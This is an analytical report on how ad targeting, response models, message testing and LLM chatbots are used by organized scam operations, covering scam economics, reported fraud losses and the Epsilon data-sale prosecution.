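# How Marketing Tools for Personalization, Message Testing and Conversation Are Used in Organized Fraud

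## How marketing optimization works and how scam operations are organized

Marketing optimization means using records of past responses to decide whom to approach with an offer, what to show them and how much to spend on reaching them. Mail-order firms developed much of it because every catalog cost money to print and mail. Advertising platforms have since automated it. Providers, the firms that supply these tools, sell consumer data, ad delivery, messaging or access to AI models.

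Some of those customers are organized scam operations, which run fraud as a business with divided roles, targets and managers. Like any seller, they need a steady supply of strangers who are likely to say yes, and they can buy, rent or copy the tools that find them. The practical question is which controls would let providers stop the fraud without disrupting ordinary marketing.

### The sales funnel and the response model

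Marketers picture a sale as a funnel. Many people see an ad, fewer click on it, fewer still start a chat or leave their contact details, and a small share buy. A conversion is the action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase, a sign-up or a deposit. A lead is the contact details of someone who has shown interest, which one firm may sell or pass on to another.

Ad software follows the same stages. Meta's *Bidding Overview*, part of its technical documentation for Facebook and Instagram advertisers, lists goals ranging from reach and link clicks, through leads and conversations, to conversions on the advertiser's own site. The chosen goal determines who sees the ad. An advertiser that chooses app installs reaches people who tend to install apps, while one that chooses clicks reaches people who tend to click but may never buy anything.

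Marketers use response models, which are statistical models that rank people by how likely they are to take up an offer. Pietsch, in a trade article for retailers, describes the usual form, in which a regression gives each known fact about a customer a weight, the weights add up to a score, and customers with similar scores share a rank, with rank 1 the most likely to respond. The ranking tends to be more useful than the raw probability, because the probability changes with the average response rate. Shepard, in *Want to drive higher responses and find a wealth of viable prospects*, gives the example of a prospect with a 4% chance of responding in a month when the average is 2%. That person has an index of 2, meaning twice the average. In a month when the average is 3%, the same index implies a 6% chance.

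The seller then needs a cutoff. If a catalog costs $1 to send and an order brings $40 in profit, mailing is profitable only above a 2.5% chance of an order, so the seller mails the 4% prospect but not the average person. Sellers can also predict the size of the response. *Optimal selection of households for direct marketing by joint modeling* uses data from a charity to model both whether a household gives and how much. A household with a 2% chance of giving $200 has an expected donation of $4, more than the $2.50 expected from one with a 5% chance of giving $50.

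The data for such a model often come from a trial run. The handbook chapter *Target Marketing* describes how the seller tries the offer on part of a list, fits the model to the results and applies it to everyone else to choose people who resemble the test buyers.

### Lookalike audiences

A lookalike audience extends that idea to people the seller has never dealt with. According to Meta's *Lookalike Audiences*, the advertiser supplies a "seed" of at least 100 people, such as past customers, and Meta finds the 1% to 20% of people in a chosen country who most resemble them. If the seed consists of people who converted on the advertiser's earlier ads, Meta trains a prediction model on up to 180 days of conversions and updates it as new ones arrive. Under Meta's *Value-Based Lookalikes*, the advertiser can also assign each past customer a number, which Meta calls arbitrary, to show what that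 customer was worth.

Since September 2025, Meta has been rolling out a block on audiences that suggest a health condition or financial status, such as "arthritis" or "high income". This prevents some crude ways of targeting vulnerable people. It would do little to stop the use of a seed list of people who have paid before, because such a list need not suggest anything about their health or wealth.

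Advertisers also have less control over targeting than they used to. According to Jon Loomer's *Lookalike Audiences*, a practitioner's guide, by the end of 2025 Meta treated a lookalike audience as only a suggestion for nine common goals, including conversions, leads and conversations. Loomer thinks ad delivery now works "like one big lookalike audience", though he concedes that nobody outside Meta can measure how much a suggested audience still matters. If he is right, a fraudster needs neither a victim list nor targeting skill, because a supply of early conversions would be enough for the platform to find people similar to those who converted.

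### A message test with numbers

Message testing means showing different versions of a message to different people and keeping the version that earns the most. For example, a seller of garden tools with a list of 220,000 people might send version A of an email to 10,000 people chosen at random and version B to another 10,000.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| People who received it | 10,000 | 10,000 |
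| Buyers | 200 | 260 |
| Response rate | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Expected buyers among the other 200,000 | 4,000 | 5,200 |

Using B's wording for the rest of the list should bring 1,200 extra sales, or $36,000 in extra profit at $30 per sale.

Some of the gap could be luck. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is √(0.020 × 0.980/10,000 + 0.026 × 0.974/10,000), or about 0.21 percentage points, and the observed gap of 0.6 points is nearly three times that. B is very probably better, but the true gain could plausibly be between about 400 and 2,000 sales. With only 1,000 people per version, the standard error would be 0.67 points, which is larger than the gap, and the seller would have learned little. A group that reaches many people can therefore detect small improvements that a smaller group cannot.

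Which version wins also depends on the measure. If A's buyers spent more, yielding $42 profit each against $30 for B's, A would have earned $8,400 in the test and B $7,800, so the seller should keep A. In practice the process has no natural end, and one marketer in Built In's *What Is a Lookalike Audience and How Can You Leverage It?* remarked that "it's not like testing is ever done."

### How the ad auction chooses

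On a large platform an ad delivery system, the software that decides which person sees which ad, does much of this work. Each time a space for an ad opens up in someone's feed, eligible ads compete for it in an auction. *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (2023) gives the formula from Meta's public descriptions:

**total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality**

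The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the desired action, and Meta's software often sets it from the advertiser's budget and chosen strategy. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will take the action. Ad quality is a score based on people's feedback and on features of the ad. The ad with the highest total wins.

Suppose a furniture shop bids $40 per sale to show an ad to a person with a 0.5% chance of buying. Before quality is counted, its ad is worth $0.20. A language app bids only $10 per sign-up, but the same person has a 3% chance of signing up, so its ad is worth $0.30. If the two ads have equal quality scores, the app wins with a quarter of the shop's bid. *Close Enough?* (2022) explains that the winner pays only the minimum needed to win, which here is about $6.67 per sign-up. If many people have hidden the app's ad and its quality score falls by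 the equivalent of $0.15 relative to the shop's, its total drops to $0.15 and the shop wins.

Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) explains that the estimated action rate draws on clicks on ads, engagement with Pages and app installs, while the quality score draws on whether people view or hide the ad and on warning signs such as sensationalized language. Each ad shown therefore gives the system another example of whether a particular person acted on a particular ad, which informs later predictions. Meta (2026) describes an ad-ranking model with about a trillion parameters that processes long histories of each person's behavior and returns results in well under a second. Since its launch on Instagram in late 2025, it has raised conversions by 3% and click-through by 5% among the users it covers.

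Meta can also change the auction odds for a whole category of ads. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, write the auction formula as advertiser bid plus quality bid, where the advertiser bid is the value of showing the ad once. They built a controller that applies a multiplier to the bids of housing ads, raising or lowering them so that the mix of people who see an ad, by gender and estimated race, comes closer to the mix the advertiser targeted. Meta deployed it for all housing ads in the United States. Its purpose was fairness, but the mechanism is relevant to fraud because a platform that can recognize a type of ad can change its odds in every auction without removing it.

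### The stages of a scam

In an automated sales conversation, software greets a person who has responded, asks a few questions to judge how promising a lead they are, answers their doubts, and then closes the sale or hands over to a human. Older chatbots followed fixed menus, but a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to write and converse, can chat freely in many languages.

Two sets of terms describe the stages of a scam. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) uses hook, line and sinker in its study of romance-baiting scams, also called pig butchering, in which the fraudster builds trust over weeks of chat and then steers the victim to a fake investment. OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) uses ping, zing and sting in describing a fake-job scheme. Both sets map fairly well onto the marketing funnel.

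| Sales funnel | Gressel and colleagues | OpenAI | What happens in the scam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness and lead generation | Hook | Ping | An ad or cold message draws replies |
| Building interest and trust | Line | Zing | Chat creates affection, excitement or fear |
| Conversion and repeat sales | Sinker | Sting | The victim pays, then faces demands for more |

The terms are not quite interchangeable. The hook includes screening, which a sales team would call lead qualification. Operators ask about work, family and investments, and drop people who have little money or too many doubts. The line is a period of weeks or months that ends when operators hand the target to senior staff, who take the money. A zing is an emotion, and the text message that serves as the ping can also provoke it. Some scams use a zing but hardly any line, such as a call from someone who poses as the police and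 demands a fine.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam that followed the sales pattern closely. OpenAI named the operation "Date Bait" and judged that it was very likely based in Cambodia. It ran paid social media ads for a fake dating service, aimed at Indonesian men with a taste for luxury. The ads led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent people to Telegram with a tracking link and a promo code. There, a "mentor" pressed them to make a series of increasingly large payments. Staff reports listed departments called "Lead Generation" and "Reception Team" and gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount staff estimated they could take in a final payment. After that payment, the scammers blocked the victim and closed the case.

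OpenAI relied mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and could not confirm their apparent takings of thousands of dollars a day. It judged that the targeted ads were a key driver of engagement, and that AI-written content alone did not appear decisive across the operations it examined. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but it is consistent with how these scams work, since the later stages cannot make up for reaching too few people at the start.

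One scam group may run several schemes at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams, using whatever story seemed to work. This resembles message testing, with whole schemes in place of different messages, although OpenAI does not describe any formal tests.

### Why response data cannot show who is being robbed

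All these tools optimize response, and response looks the same whether the seller serves the buyer or defrauds them. A $250 deposit with a real broker and one with a fake broker can be recorded as the same event. The auction formula includes the chance that a person will act but not what the person gets in return. Romance-baiting operators screen people for money and susceptibility to manipulation, which serve the same purpose as the charity's predictions of how much a household might give and how likely it is to give.

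The auction can even favor scammers, because they don't spend money delivering what they sell. A training company that charges $250 for a course and spends $200 to deliver it can afford at most $50 to win a customer. A scammer who takes $250 and delivers nothing can afford several times as much, even after paying staff and laundering the money, and so can outbid the company when their action rates and quality scores are equal.

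Ad quality might correct for this, since people can hide or report an ad, but victims of a slow scam complain late. Romance-baiting operators move the chat to encrypted apps early on, and Gressel and colleagues found that these operators often let victims make real withdrawals at first. A victim may therefore look and feel like a satisfied customer for some weeks. To separate the two uses, a control has to use something besides early response: who the advertiser is, where the ad leads, or what later happens to the people who paid.

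### Three relations between provider and fraudster

How much a control can achieve also depends on how the fraudsters came by the tool.

In a knowing sale, the provider understands that its customer is defrauding people and serves it anyway. Better screening software will not help much, because the provider already has the information and chooses to ignore it, but liability or prosecution could change its conduct. Proof depends on what particular employees knew, so emails and internal records matter more than the design of the product.

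A provider is deceived when a customer hides its purpose. On the available evidence, Date Bait is such a case, because OpenAI's policies prohibit using its tools for scams, and it banned the ChatGPT accounts and one customer that used its models through the API. Identity checks, monitoring and shared warnings can work in these cases. The July 2026 investigation, for example, began with a lead from WhatsApp. But the line between a deceived provider and one that knowingly sells to scammers is blurred, because a provider may suspect a customer for months and keep taking its money.

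Fraudsters may also build their own versions of these tools, which leaves providers with no account to close. Gressel and colleagues found that scam compounds either bought cheap replicas of investment platforms or developed their own, and that their software teams worked on automating the hook and on tools for deepfakes and translation. Providers can still act when the fraudsters' tools depend on an outside service, such as an ad platform that brings in victims or a commercial model that powers the tools.

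One operation can use both commercial and in-house tools. The same interviews describe workers pasting victims' messages into ordinary ChatGPT accounts while in-house teams built other tools. Banning those accounts would remove only some of the operation's tools.

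## Scam economics: models, reported losses and payment records

Losing a tool reduces a scam operation's profit only by the amount the tool added. Scammers don't publish financial accounts, so most of what outsiders know about their profits comes from economic models, victims' complaints and cryptocurrency payments recorded on public ledgers called blockchains.

### Whom a scammer should pursue

Fraudsters waste effort on the wrong people, much as spam filters block the wrong emails. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, modeled that problem at Microsoft Research. A few of the people a scammer reaches would pay if the scammer pursued them, most would not, and the scammer can't be sure who is who without spending time on them. The model needs five quantities:

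- d, the share of people contacted who would pay
- t, the share of those payers whom the scammer pursues
- f, the share of non-payers whom the scammer pursues
- G, the net gain from a payer
- C, the cost of pursuing a non-payer

The average profit per person contacted is then

**profit = d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C**

A scammer who pursues everyone has t = f = 1 and makes money only if d exceeds C/(G + C). If 1% of people would pay, each victim has to bring in more than 99 times the cost of a failed attempt.

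When that condition fails, the scammer has to choose. Herley assumes that it gives each person a score, as a response model does, and works down the list from the top. Each step down the list adds a few payers (dt) and a few non-payers (df), and changes profit by d·G·dt − (1 − d)·C·df. The scammer should stop when that change reaches zero, which happens when

**dt/df = (1 − d)·C / (d·G)**

The left side is high at the top of the list, where payers are concentrated, and decreases further down the list. The right side is the threshold the next lead has to meet.

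Suppose that 0.1% of people would pay, a victim brings in $2,000 and each non-payer costs $20 in staff time. The required ratio is (0.999 × 20)/(0.001 × 2,000), or about 10. A person is worth pursuing only if their score is at least ten times as common among payers as among non-payers, which means about a 1% chance of payment. If the cost falls to $0.20, the ratio falls to about 0.1 and a 0.01% chance is enough, so leads that a human-staffed operation would discard become worth pursuing.

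The same logic answers the question in Herley's title, why Nigerian scammers say they are from Nigeria. A mass email costs almost nothing to send, and the expense starts when people reply. An absurd story about West African millions puts off almost everyone who would have chatted for a week and then backed out, so the few who do reply are unusually likely to pay. A more believable email would probably catch more victims but make less profit.

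### Better targeting and cheaper conversation

Better targeting lets the scammer reach more payers for a given number of non-payers, so it improves t for every value of f. Cheaper conversation lowers C but does not change the ranking.

The table applies the formula to a million people, of whom 1,000 would pay $2,000 each. It uses Herley's assumption that scores follow a bell curve among both payers and non-payers. "Ranking accuracy" is the chance that a randomly chosen payer scores higher than a randomly chosen non-payer.

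| Ranking accuracy | Cost per non-payer | Payers pursued | Non-payers pursued | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $20 | 358 | 14,800 | $421,000 |
| 95% | $20 | 569 | 15,700 | $825,000 |
| 90% | $0.20 | 985 | 642,000 | $1.84 million |
| 95% | $0.20 | 984 | 431,000 | $1.88 million |

When conversation is expensive, better targeting nearly doubles the scammer's profit and hardly changes how many non-payers the scammer pursues. Cheap conversation more than quadruples the profit, but the scammer then pursues 43 times as many people who will never pay. Once conversation is cheap, better targeting adds only about 2% to profit. The two tools are partly substitutes, so a provider that stops selling good data to scammers would do more damage to an operation that pays for labor than to one that has automated its chats. Automation also carries a risk for the scammer that the formula leaves out,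 because hundreds of thousands of annoyed non-payers can report the account and give providers more evidence to act on.

As potential victims become rarer, the number a scammer can profitably find falls even faster. In one of Herley's examples, a victim is worth nine times the cost of a failure and the ranking accuracy is 90%. When the share of potential payers falls from 10% to 1%, the most profitable strategy finds about 24 times fewer victims, because the scammer also has to be more selective.

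Limited money and data restrict scammers further. Herley considers a scammer who spends $20 per attempt and expects one victim in 1,000. The scammer has a 37% chance of finding no victims in the first 1,000 attempts, which would mean losing $20,000 without knowing whether the cause was bad luck or a misjudged scheme. At $0.20 per attempt, the same 1,000 failures would cost $200.

A scammer might need hundreds of known victims to train a very accurate ranking of whom to target, but when victims are rare, the scammer can't afford to find that many without an accurate ranking. At one victim per 1,000 people, finding 300 at random takes 300,000 attempts. That would cost about $6 million at $20 per attempt, ten times what the victims would pay, but only $60,000 at $0.20. Herley also doubted that criminals could pool their data, since they compete for the same victims. An ad delivery system avoids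 much of this problem because it has already learned from other advertisers' results who tends to act on which ads.

### What large language models change

Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argue that human-run scams are limited by the labor of talking people into paying, not by the number of replies. They think people who test whether ChatGPT writes better phishing emails are looking at the wrong risk, because an LLM would let one scammer run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once, day and night, in any language.

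In the model this is a fall in C, and the table suggests that they are right about the direction. The result is also fairly robust. If only half as many people would pay the machine, the scammer still makes about $865,000 at $0.20 per failure, twice as much as with the better human closers at $20. If a human has to take over with one non-payer in twenty, at $20 each, the average cost of a failure rises to $1.20, and profit is still about $1.45 million.

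The size of the effect depends on the starting cost, and $20 is an assumption. Some insiders say coerced labor is cheaper than AI, and an operation that already spends very little per chat would save little by automating. Making conversation cheaper also doesn't supply the million people to talk to. Once staff time no longer limits an operation, the number of people it can reach will, so demand for ads and leads should rise. Herley's model also has only one attacker. If many operations automate and pursue the same people, each will find fewer who still have money and haven't learned to be suspicious.

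The gain per victim also matters. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) sorts scams by how much interaction they need. Fake lottery prizes and parcel fees need almost none, while tech-support fraud needs staff on call for a short, intense session. Both types usually take less than $2,000 per victim. Romance-baiting scams need far more chat but can bring in tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars per victim. Scammers who take $200,000 from a victim can spend $2,000 on each failed attempt and have the same ratio of spending to gain as those who take $2,000 and spend $20. This helps explain why romance-baiting scams were profitable with human labor.

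If that is right, LLMs may matter most for victims who have less money. If a month of chat costs $200 in wages and has a 1% chance of success, the scammer needs victims who can pay about $20,000 to break even. Cutting the cost to $2 lowers that amount to $200.

Herley proposes changing the formula's inputs directly by adding plausible targets who never pay. With a 90% ranking and a gain 20 times the cost, his model gives a 45-fold drop in victims when the share of payers falls from 1% to 0.1%, and a 3,500-fold drop when it falls from one in 100,000 to one in a million. Spokoyny and colleagues built a system that could serve this purpose, although they wanted it mainly for collecting transcripts. It uses an LLM to play 37 invented people on social media, and a pilot version kept one scammer talking for 28 days. Cheap conversation weakens this defense too, because the time a decoy wastes may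 now cost the scammer 20 cents in computing instead of $20 in staff time.

### Why fraud can outbid honest sellers

Profit per person contacted is also the most an operation can pay to reach one more person. That is 42 cents in the table's first row and $1.84 in the third, so a scammer who automates the chat can pay over four times as much to reach the same person.

A fake shop can outbid an honest one in an ad auction because it doesn't deliver anything. An honest shop with a $20 margin on a $100 sale can spend at most $20 on advertising per sale, while a fake shop that loses 30% of its takings to refunds, payment fees and replacement accounts can spend up to $70. To show an ad to a person with a 1% chance of buying, the honest shop can therefore bid at most $0.20 and the fake shop up to $0.70. The winner rarely pays its full bid, so the fake shop often keeps much of the difference between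 the two bids.

The fake shop can also cut its price freely. At $60, the honest shop would lose $20 on every sale before ad costs, while the fake shop would have $42 left. If the lower price doubled the chance of a purchase to 2%, the fake shop could bid up to $0.84, more than at full price.

Tuoi Tre News' *Fake gifts, real losses as AI ads proliferate* (2026) describes AI-made videos that advertised heated robes styled after Disney gowns in the weeks before Black Friday. The videos suggested that H&M stocked the robes. It did not, but customers came asking for them. Tia Evans spent more than $200 on four similar robes from an online shop that soon went offline. She took the risk because she had seen the ad so many times on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Advertisers can buy that repetition by bidding high, and she took it as a sign that the shop was real. A digital media expert in the article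 said that sellers try "hundreds of ad variations" to find an audience for the fake product.

Honest sellers, however, have the large advantage of repeat customers. If the average buyer makes five purchases at a $20 margin each, an honest shop can spend up to $100 to win that buyer and can outbid a fake shop. Fake shops rarely get a second order, although Herley notes that people who have paid one scammer may be more likely to fall for another who offers to recover their money. The argument therefore applies best to one-off purchases and new shops.

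It also shows how much a control would have to cost the scammer. In the $100 example, the fake shop loses its advantage over a one-off honest sale only when refunds, fees and lost accounts take 80% of its revenue. Banks can increase the share lost by refunding buyers, payment firms by holding back payouts, and ad platforms by charging suspected scammers more, as Meta has done with penalty bids.

### What victims report

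The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) publishes the main US count of online crime losses. According to PPC Land, victims reported $20.877 billion in losses across 1,008,597 complaints for 2025, with losses up 26% from the previous year. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) attributes $17.7 billion of the losses, or 85%, to fraud.

Phishing and spoofing drew the most complaints, at 191,561, but investment scams caused the largest losses, at $8.6 billion from 72,984 complaints, or about $118,500 each. IC3 lists $2.1 billion in losses for tech and customer support scams, $929 million for romance scams and $503 million for goods or payments that never arrived. These categories may split a single scheme, since a victim of a romance-baiting scam could reasonably file under either romance or investment. According to AARP's account of the same data,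 people aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion, about 60% more than in 2024.

The trend gives a rough check on the prediction that LLMs would set off a wave of fraud. In Senate testimony, Winters (2026) gives reported losses of $3.5 billion in 2019, $6.9 billion in 2021 and $12.5 billion in 2023. Together with the 2025 total, these figures show growth of 97%, 81% and 67% over successive two-year periods. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the fastest percentage growth came before scammers could have used it, although each rise was larger in dollars than the one before. Reported losses were already climbing fast before ChatGPT's release, but the series can't show what would have happened without LLMs.

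IC3 counts losses only from people who realize what happened, know where to report it and choose to do so. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* multiplies IC3's 2025 total by 7.1 to estimate losses including unreported ones, which gives $148.2 billion. It uses the same multiplier for each type of fraud, which puts investment losses at $61.4 billion.

That assumption is a strong one, because someone who loses $118,500 is probably more likely to file a complaint than someone who loses $40 on a robe. If victims reported half of all investment losses by value, the true figure would be about $17 billion. If they reported only a twentieth of losses on undelivered goods, that category would be about $10 billion instead of half a billion. The total could be well below or above $148 billion, and the mix of scams would look very different. For this reason, the US Federal Trade Commission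 publishes a range when it makes its own adjustment for under-reporting.

Data on where scams happen are even rougher. Consumer Federation of America (2026) cites figures from the Better Business Bureau (BBB), a network of nonprofits that takes complaints about businesses, in which Facebook accounts for 57% of the online platforms associated with scams, Instagram for 22% and WhatsApp for 8%. Meta owns all three. The ranking doesn't adjust for each platform's number of users or the time they spend there, and it doesn't separate paid ads from direct messages. The federation also cites a Global Anti-Scam Alliance finding that 81% of US scam attempts occurred on platforms with direct messaging. Since almost every large social platform has that feature, the figure is weak evidence of how the scammers reached people.

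### Counting the scams that used AI

IC3 counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report for 2025. According to PPC Land, there were 22,364 of these complaints, with $893 million in losses, or about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints.

Investment scams cause large losses with or without AI, so the mix of crimes could explain why scammers take about twice as much in AI-related cases. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams. That is 71% of the AI total, compared with investment scams' share of about 41% of all losses.

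IC3's "AI Related" label is a tracking descriptor that can be added only after another crime type has been selected, and it depends on someone noticing the AI. A victim may spot a fake celebrity video but is unlikely to know that an LLM wrote the friendly messages, and won't know whether the operation used AI to rank leads or choose ads. The FBI has said that its AI figures may be too low. They may also include cases that didn't involve AI, because a victim may blame AI for a photo that the scammer stole. Consumer Federation of America's $6.3 billion estimate for AI-enabled fraud matches the $893 million multiplied by 7.1, so it carries over the label's errors as well as the doubts about the multiplier.

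Other counts show mentions of AI rising quickly. Microsoft researchers analyzed 531,000 fraud reports to AARP and the BBB, and AARP says they found a 20-fold rise from 2023 to 2025 in scams that victims identified as AI-enabled. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Ads Are Flooding Black Friday With Fake Gifts*, the BBB's count of scam reports that mention AI rose from 1,855 in 2025 to 4,312 in 2026 by late November. Brown (2026), in *90% of BBB customer reviews that mention AI services express negative experience*, says the BBB had received more than 100,000 items mentioning AI or automation over three years, but that total includes reviews and complaints about ordinary businesses, so it doesn't measure fraud.

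A 132% rise in AI mentions is hard to interpret without knowing how fast all reports grew. Both figures are available for Wisconsin. WisBusiness' *AI-powered scams on the rise in Wisconsin, driving higher consumer financial losses* (2026) reports that AI mentions there rose 238% in the first seven months of 2026 compared with 2025, while all scam reports rose 132%. The share of reports mentioning AI therefore rose by about half, much less than the 238% increase in mentions suggests.

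In the same release, the average loss in AI-related reports rises from $778 to $5,587. This increase deserves little weight because the release's percentages are consistent with a sample of only 44 reports, 24 of them with losses, compared with 13 reports the year before. In samples this small, one or two large losses could produce most of the increase.

Surveys produce much larger figures than complaint counts. Tuoi Tre News cites an October 2026 shopping survey in which 43% of Americans said AI-generated ads had duped them. Taken literally, that is more than 100 million adults, compared with a few thousand BBB reports. Under-reporting explains some of the gap, but "duped" can also cover a robe that arrives smaller and cheaper than it looked in the video, which many buyers would never think to report as a scam.

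### What payment records add

Blockchain records show payments whether or not victims report them. Analysts start with wallet addresses tied to known scams, look for others that seem to belong to the same owners, and add up the money sent to them. Spokoyny and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Mei that used this approach to estimate $75 billion in direct losses to romance-baiting scams between 2020 and 2024.

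That estimate is a useful check on the complaint data because it includes victims who never told anyone and isn't confined to one country's reporting system. But a ledger shows that money moved, not why, so the total depends on how well the analysts grouped the wallets. The estimate will be too high if they mistake an ordinary trader's wallet for a scammer's or count the same money twice as it moves between criminals. Missed wallets make it too low, as do bank transfers that were never converted to cryptocurrency, which the analysts can't see. The figure also isn't directly comparable with IC3's, since it covers several years and one type of scam.

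Payment records can also show what scammers buy. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis firm, has found that scam operations with payment links to AI vendors took in several times as much per operation as those without them. This is better evidence than any complaint count on whether AI tools make fraud more profitable, because it relies on purchases rather than on what victims noticed, but it doesn't show that AI raised the revenue.

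Large operations buy more of everything, so operations that buy AI tools can have higher average revenue than those that don't, even if the tools have no effect on revenue. Consider a hypothetical market in which 100 large operations each take $3 million and 400 small ones each take $500,000. If 60% of the large operations and 10% of the small ones buy AI tools, the buyers will average $2 million, about 2.7 times the $750,000 average for the rest.

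Causation could also run the other way, with operations buying new software after a profitable year. AI use may also be easier to detect in big operations. One that makes thousands of transfers gives analysts more chances to find a link to an AI vendor, while a small one that pays for a chatbot by credit card will appear to use no AI.

A stronger test would compare operations' revenue before and after their first AI purchase with that of similar operations that bought later. Another test could use account bans. If OpenAI closed an operation's accounts on a known date and analysts could identify its wallets, a lasting fall in its income compared with similar operations would be good evidence that the tool had mattered. If its income barely changed, the operation had probably found a substitute or had never needed the tool much.

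## Criminal cases against marketing firms that sold data to fraudsters

Payment records can only suggest what scammers buy, so the best evidence of what sellers know about these customers comes from a criminal case in Colorado against Epsilon Data Management, one of the world's largest marketing companies. Epsilon admitted that between July 2008 and July 2017 one of its sales units sold data on more than 30 million Americans to people running mail fraud. A jury later convicted two former employees.

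Much of what follows comes from the statement of facts in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with Epsilon, which accepted those facts as true and promised not to contradict them. The department's *Superseding Indictment* (2022) of the two employees, Robert Reger and David Lytle, quotes more of their emails. It deserves somewhat less weight because it contains prosecutors' allegations from before the trial, and a guilty verdict doesn't confirm every detail.

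### A small unit with dozens of fraudulent clients

Epsilon's data business served about 2,000 clients at a time. Its Direct to Consumer Unit, which worked with companies that sell by post, brought in about 1% of Epsilon's revenue. Staff called some of the unit's clients "opportunistic" and the people who answered their letters, many of them elderly, "opportunity seekers". Employees knew that dozens of the opportunistic clients were committing fraud.

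Two schemes were especially common. In sweepstakes fraud, thousands of people received an official-looking letter telling them they had won a large prize and only had to pay a small fee to collect it. In astrology fraud, a supposed psychic claimed to have had a vision about the reader and offered personal guidance or a magical object for a fee. Everyone got much the same letter, and people who paid received nothing of value. Other deceptive mailers offered car warranties, dietary supplements and government grants.

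### How the response model served fraud

Epsilon sold fraudsters the same service that it sold to honest advertisers:

1. The client gave Epsilon records of its dealings with existing customers. A fraudulent client's customers were its victims.
2. Epsilon combined these records with data from other clients, mainly in the same industry.
3. Its response model used the combined data to predict who would answer the client's letters. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Senior Executive and Former Sales Manager Convicted of Selling Data*, the database covered 100 million US households.
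4. Epsilon sold the client the names and addresses of the likely responders.
5. The payments that followed became further response data, which could improve later lists.

The lists that Epsilon sold to fraudsters drew partly on data about the customers and members of legitimate businesses, nonprofits and charities. Someone who gave to a charity could therefore end up on a sweepstakes list without any wrongdoing by the charity. The fraudsters' records also improved Epsilon's models for legitimate clients, so Epsilon gained more from fraudulent clients than the price of the lists.

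When each victim pays so little, a better list can determine whether a scheme makes money. In a 2017 email, Lytle described a client that took $20 from a buyer and sent back about 50 cents' worth of paper and postage. If each letter soliciting that payment also cost 50 cents and 2% of recipients responded, mailing 10,000 letters would cost $5,000 and bring in $3,900 after the cost of filling the orders, a loss of $1,100. If a modeled list doubled the response rate to 4%, the same mailing would make $2,800 before the price of the list, so the mailer could pay up to 28 cents per name without losing money.

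The model was also good at finding people who would pay repeatedly. The Department of Justice's *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data* describes a client that bought nearly 100 lists and used them to take more than $23.7 million from over 218,000 people, or about $109 each. More than 12,000 of them paid over 20 times, and Epsilon's own data showed the repeated payments. This group was less than 6% of the victims, but if they paid about $20 each time, they supplied at least a fifth of the money.

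### What the employees knew

New clients generally sent Epsilon samples of the letters they planned to mail. Sometimes the sample and the size of the order were enough to prove fraud. In April 2017, for example, a sweepstakes company asked for data on thousands of people and supplied a letter telling each recipient that they had won millions of dollars, which could not have been true for all of them.

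The agreement identifies employees only by letter, but the indictment attributes the same emails to Lytle. He noticed that the company used Gmail addresses and a private mailbox, and claimed 178,000 customers although it had registered its name within the previous 60 days. "We have to be careful, but I think they will mail aggressively," he wrote. He also told a colleague to keep the client on a "short (receivables) leash", which would limit how much it could owe Epsilon if the authorities closed it down.

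Epsilon sold the company 5,000 names in May. When the company stopped mailing in July, Lytle joked that the first mailing must have lost money, then added, "Or they went to jail. It's all the same." The company soon asked for more data, and Epsilon supplied another 24,000 names.

Epsilon worked with one astrology client from 2008 until November 2014, when a federal court ordered the client to stop committing mail fraud. According to the indictment, a manager raised concerns about the client's letters in 2010, but kept working on the account after Reger replied that somebody else would take it over if he dropped it. After the court order, the manager wrote that the client had brought in revenue for five years before "the law caught up with them".

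Even then, Epsilon's staff kept using the client's data. In October 2015, Lytle offered another potential client a model built from the earlier client's list of victims, and in February 2016 he and the manager used the same data to work on another model for fraudulent clients. Closing a fraudulent client's account therefore did little to protect its victims, because data on their past payments could still help other fraudsters find them.

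In September 2016, the Department of Justice announced civil and criminal actions against a global network of mail fraud schemes that included many of the unit's clients. "We all knew he was crooked," Reger wrote of one man named in an announcement. Prosecutors alleged that less than a month later, Lytle helped sign a sweepstakes client that expected to send 750,000 letters a year. In 2012, he had noted that the client's representative used a "designated convict", a person whose name went on mailing permits so that the real client would escape blame.

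### The settlement, convictions and appeal

In January 2021, prosecutors charged Epsilon with one count of conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud, then agreed to defer the case for 30 months. Under this kind of agreement, a company admits the facts and accepts conditions, and prosecutors ask the court to dismiss the charge if the company complies. The court approved the deferral on January 27, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Epsilon Data Management, LLC* (2021).

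Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million, made up of $127.5 million for victims and a $22.5 million penalty. Prosecutors set the penalty below the $30 million to $60 million range in federal sentencing guidelines because Epsilon had cooperated extensively. The company had not reported itself, but it investigated the sales, parted with the employees it knew were involved and dissolved the unit. By September 2024, the victims' fund had returned $122 million to more than 200,000 people, an average of about $600 each.

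According to AARP's *Big Data Firm Helped Fraudsters Pull Off Sweepstakes, Astrology Scams*, Alliance Data Systems covered all costs of the Epsilon case, including the penalty. Alliance owned Epsilon at the time of the data sales and sold the company to the advertising group Publicis in 2019.

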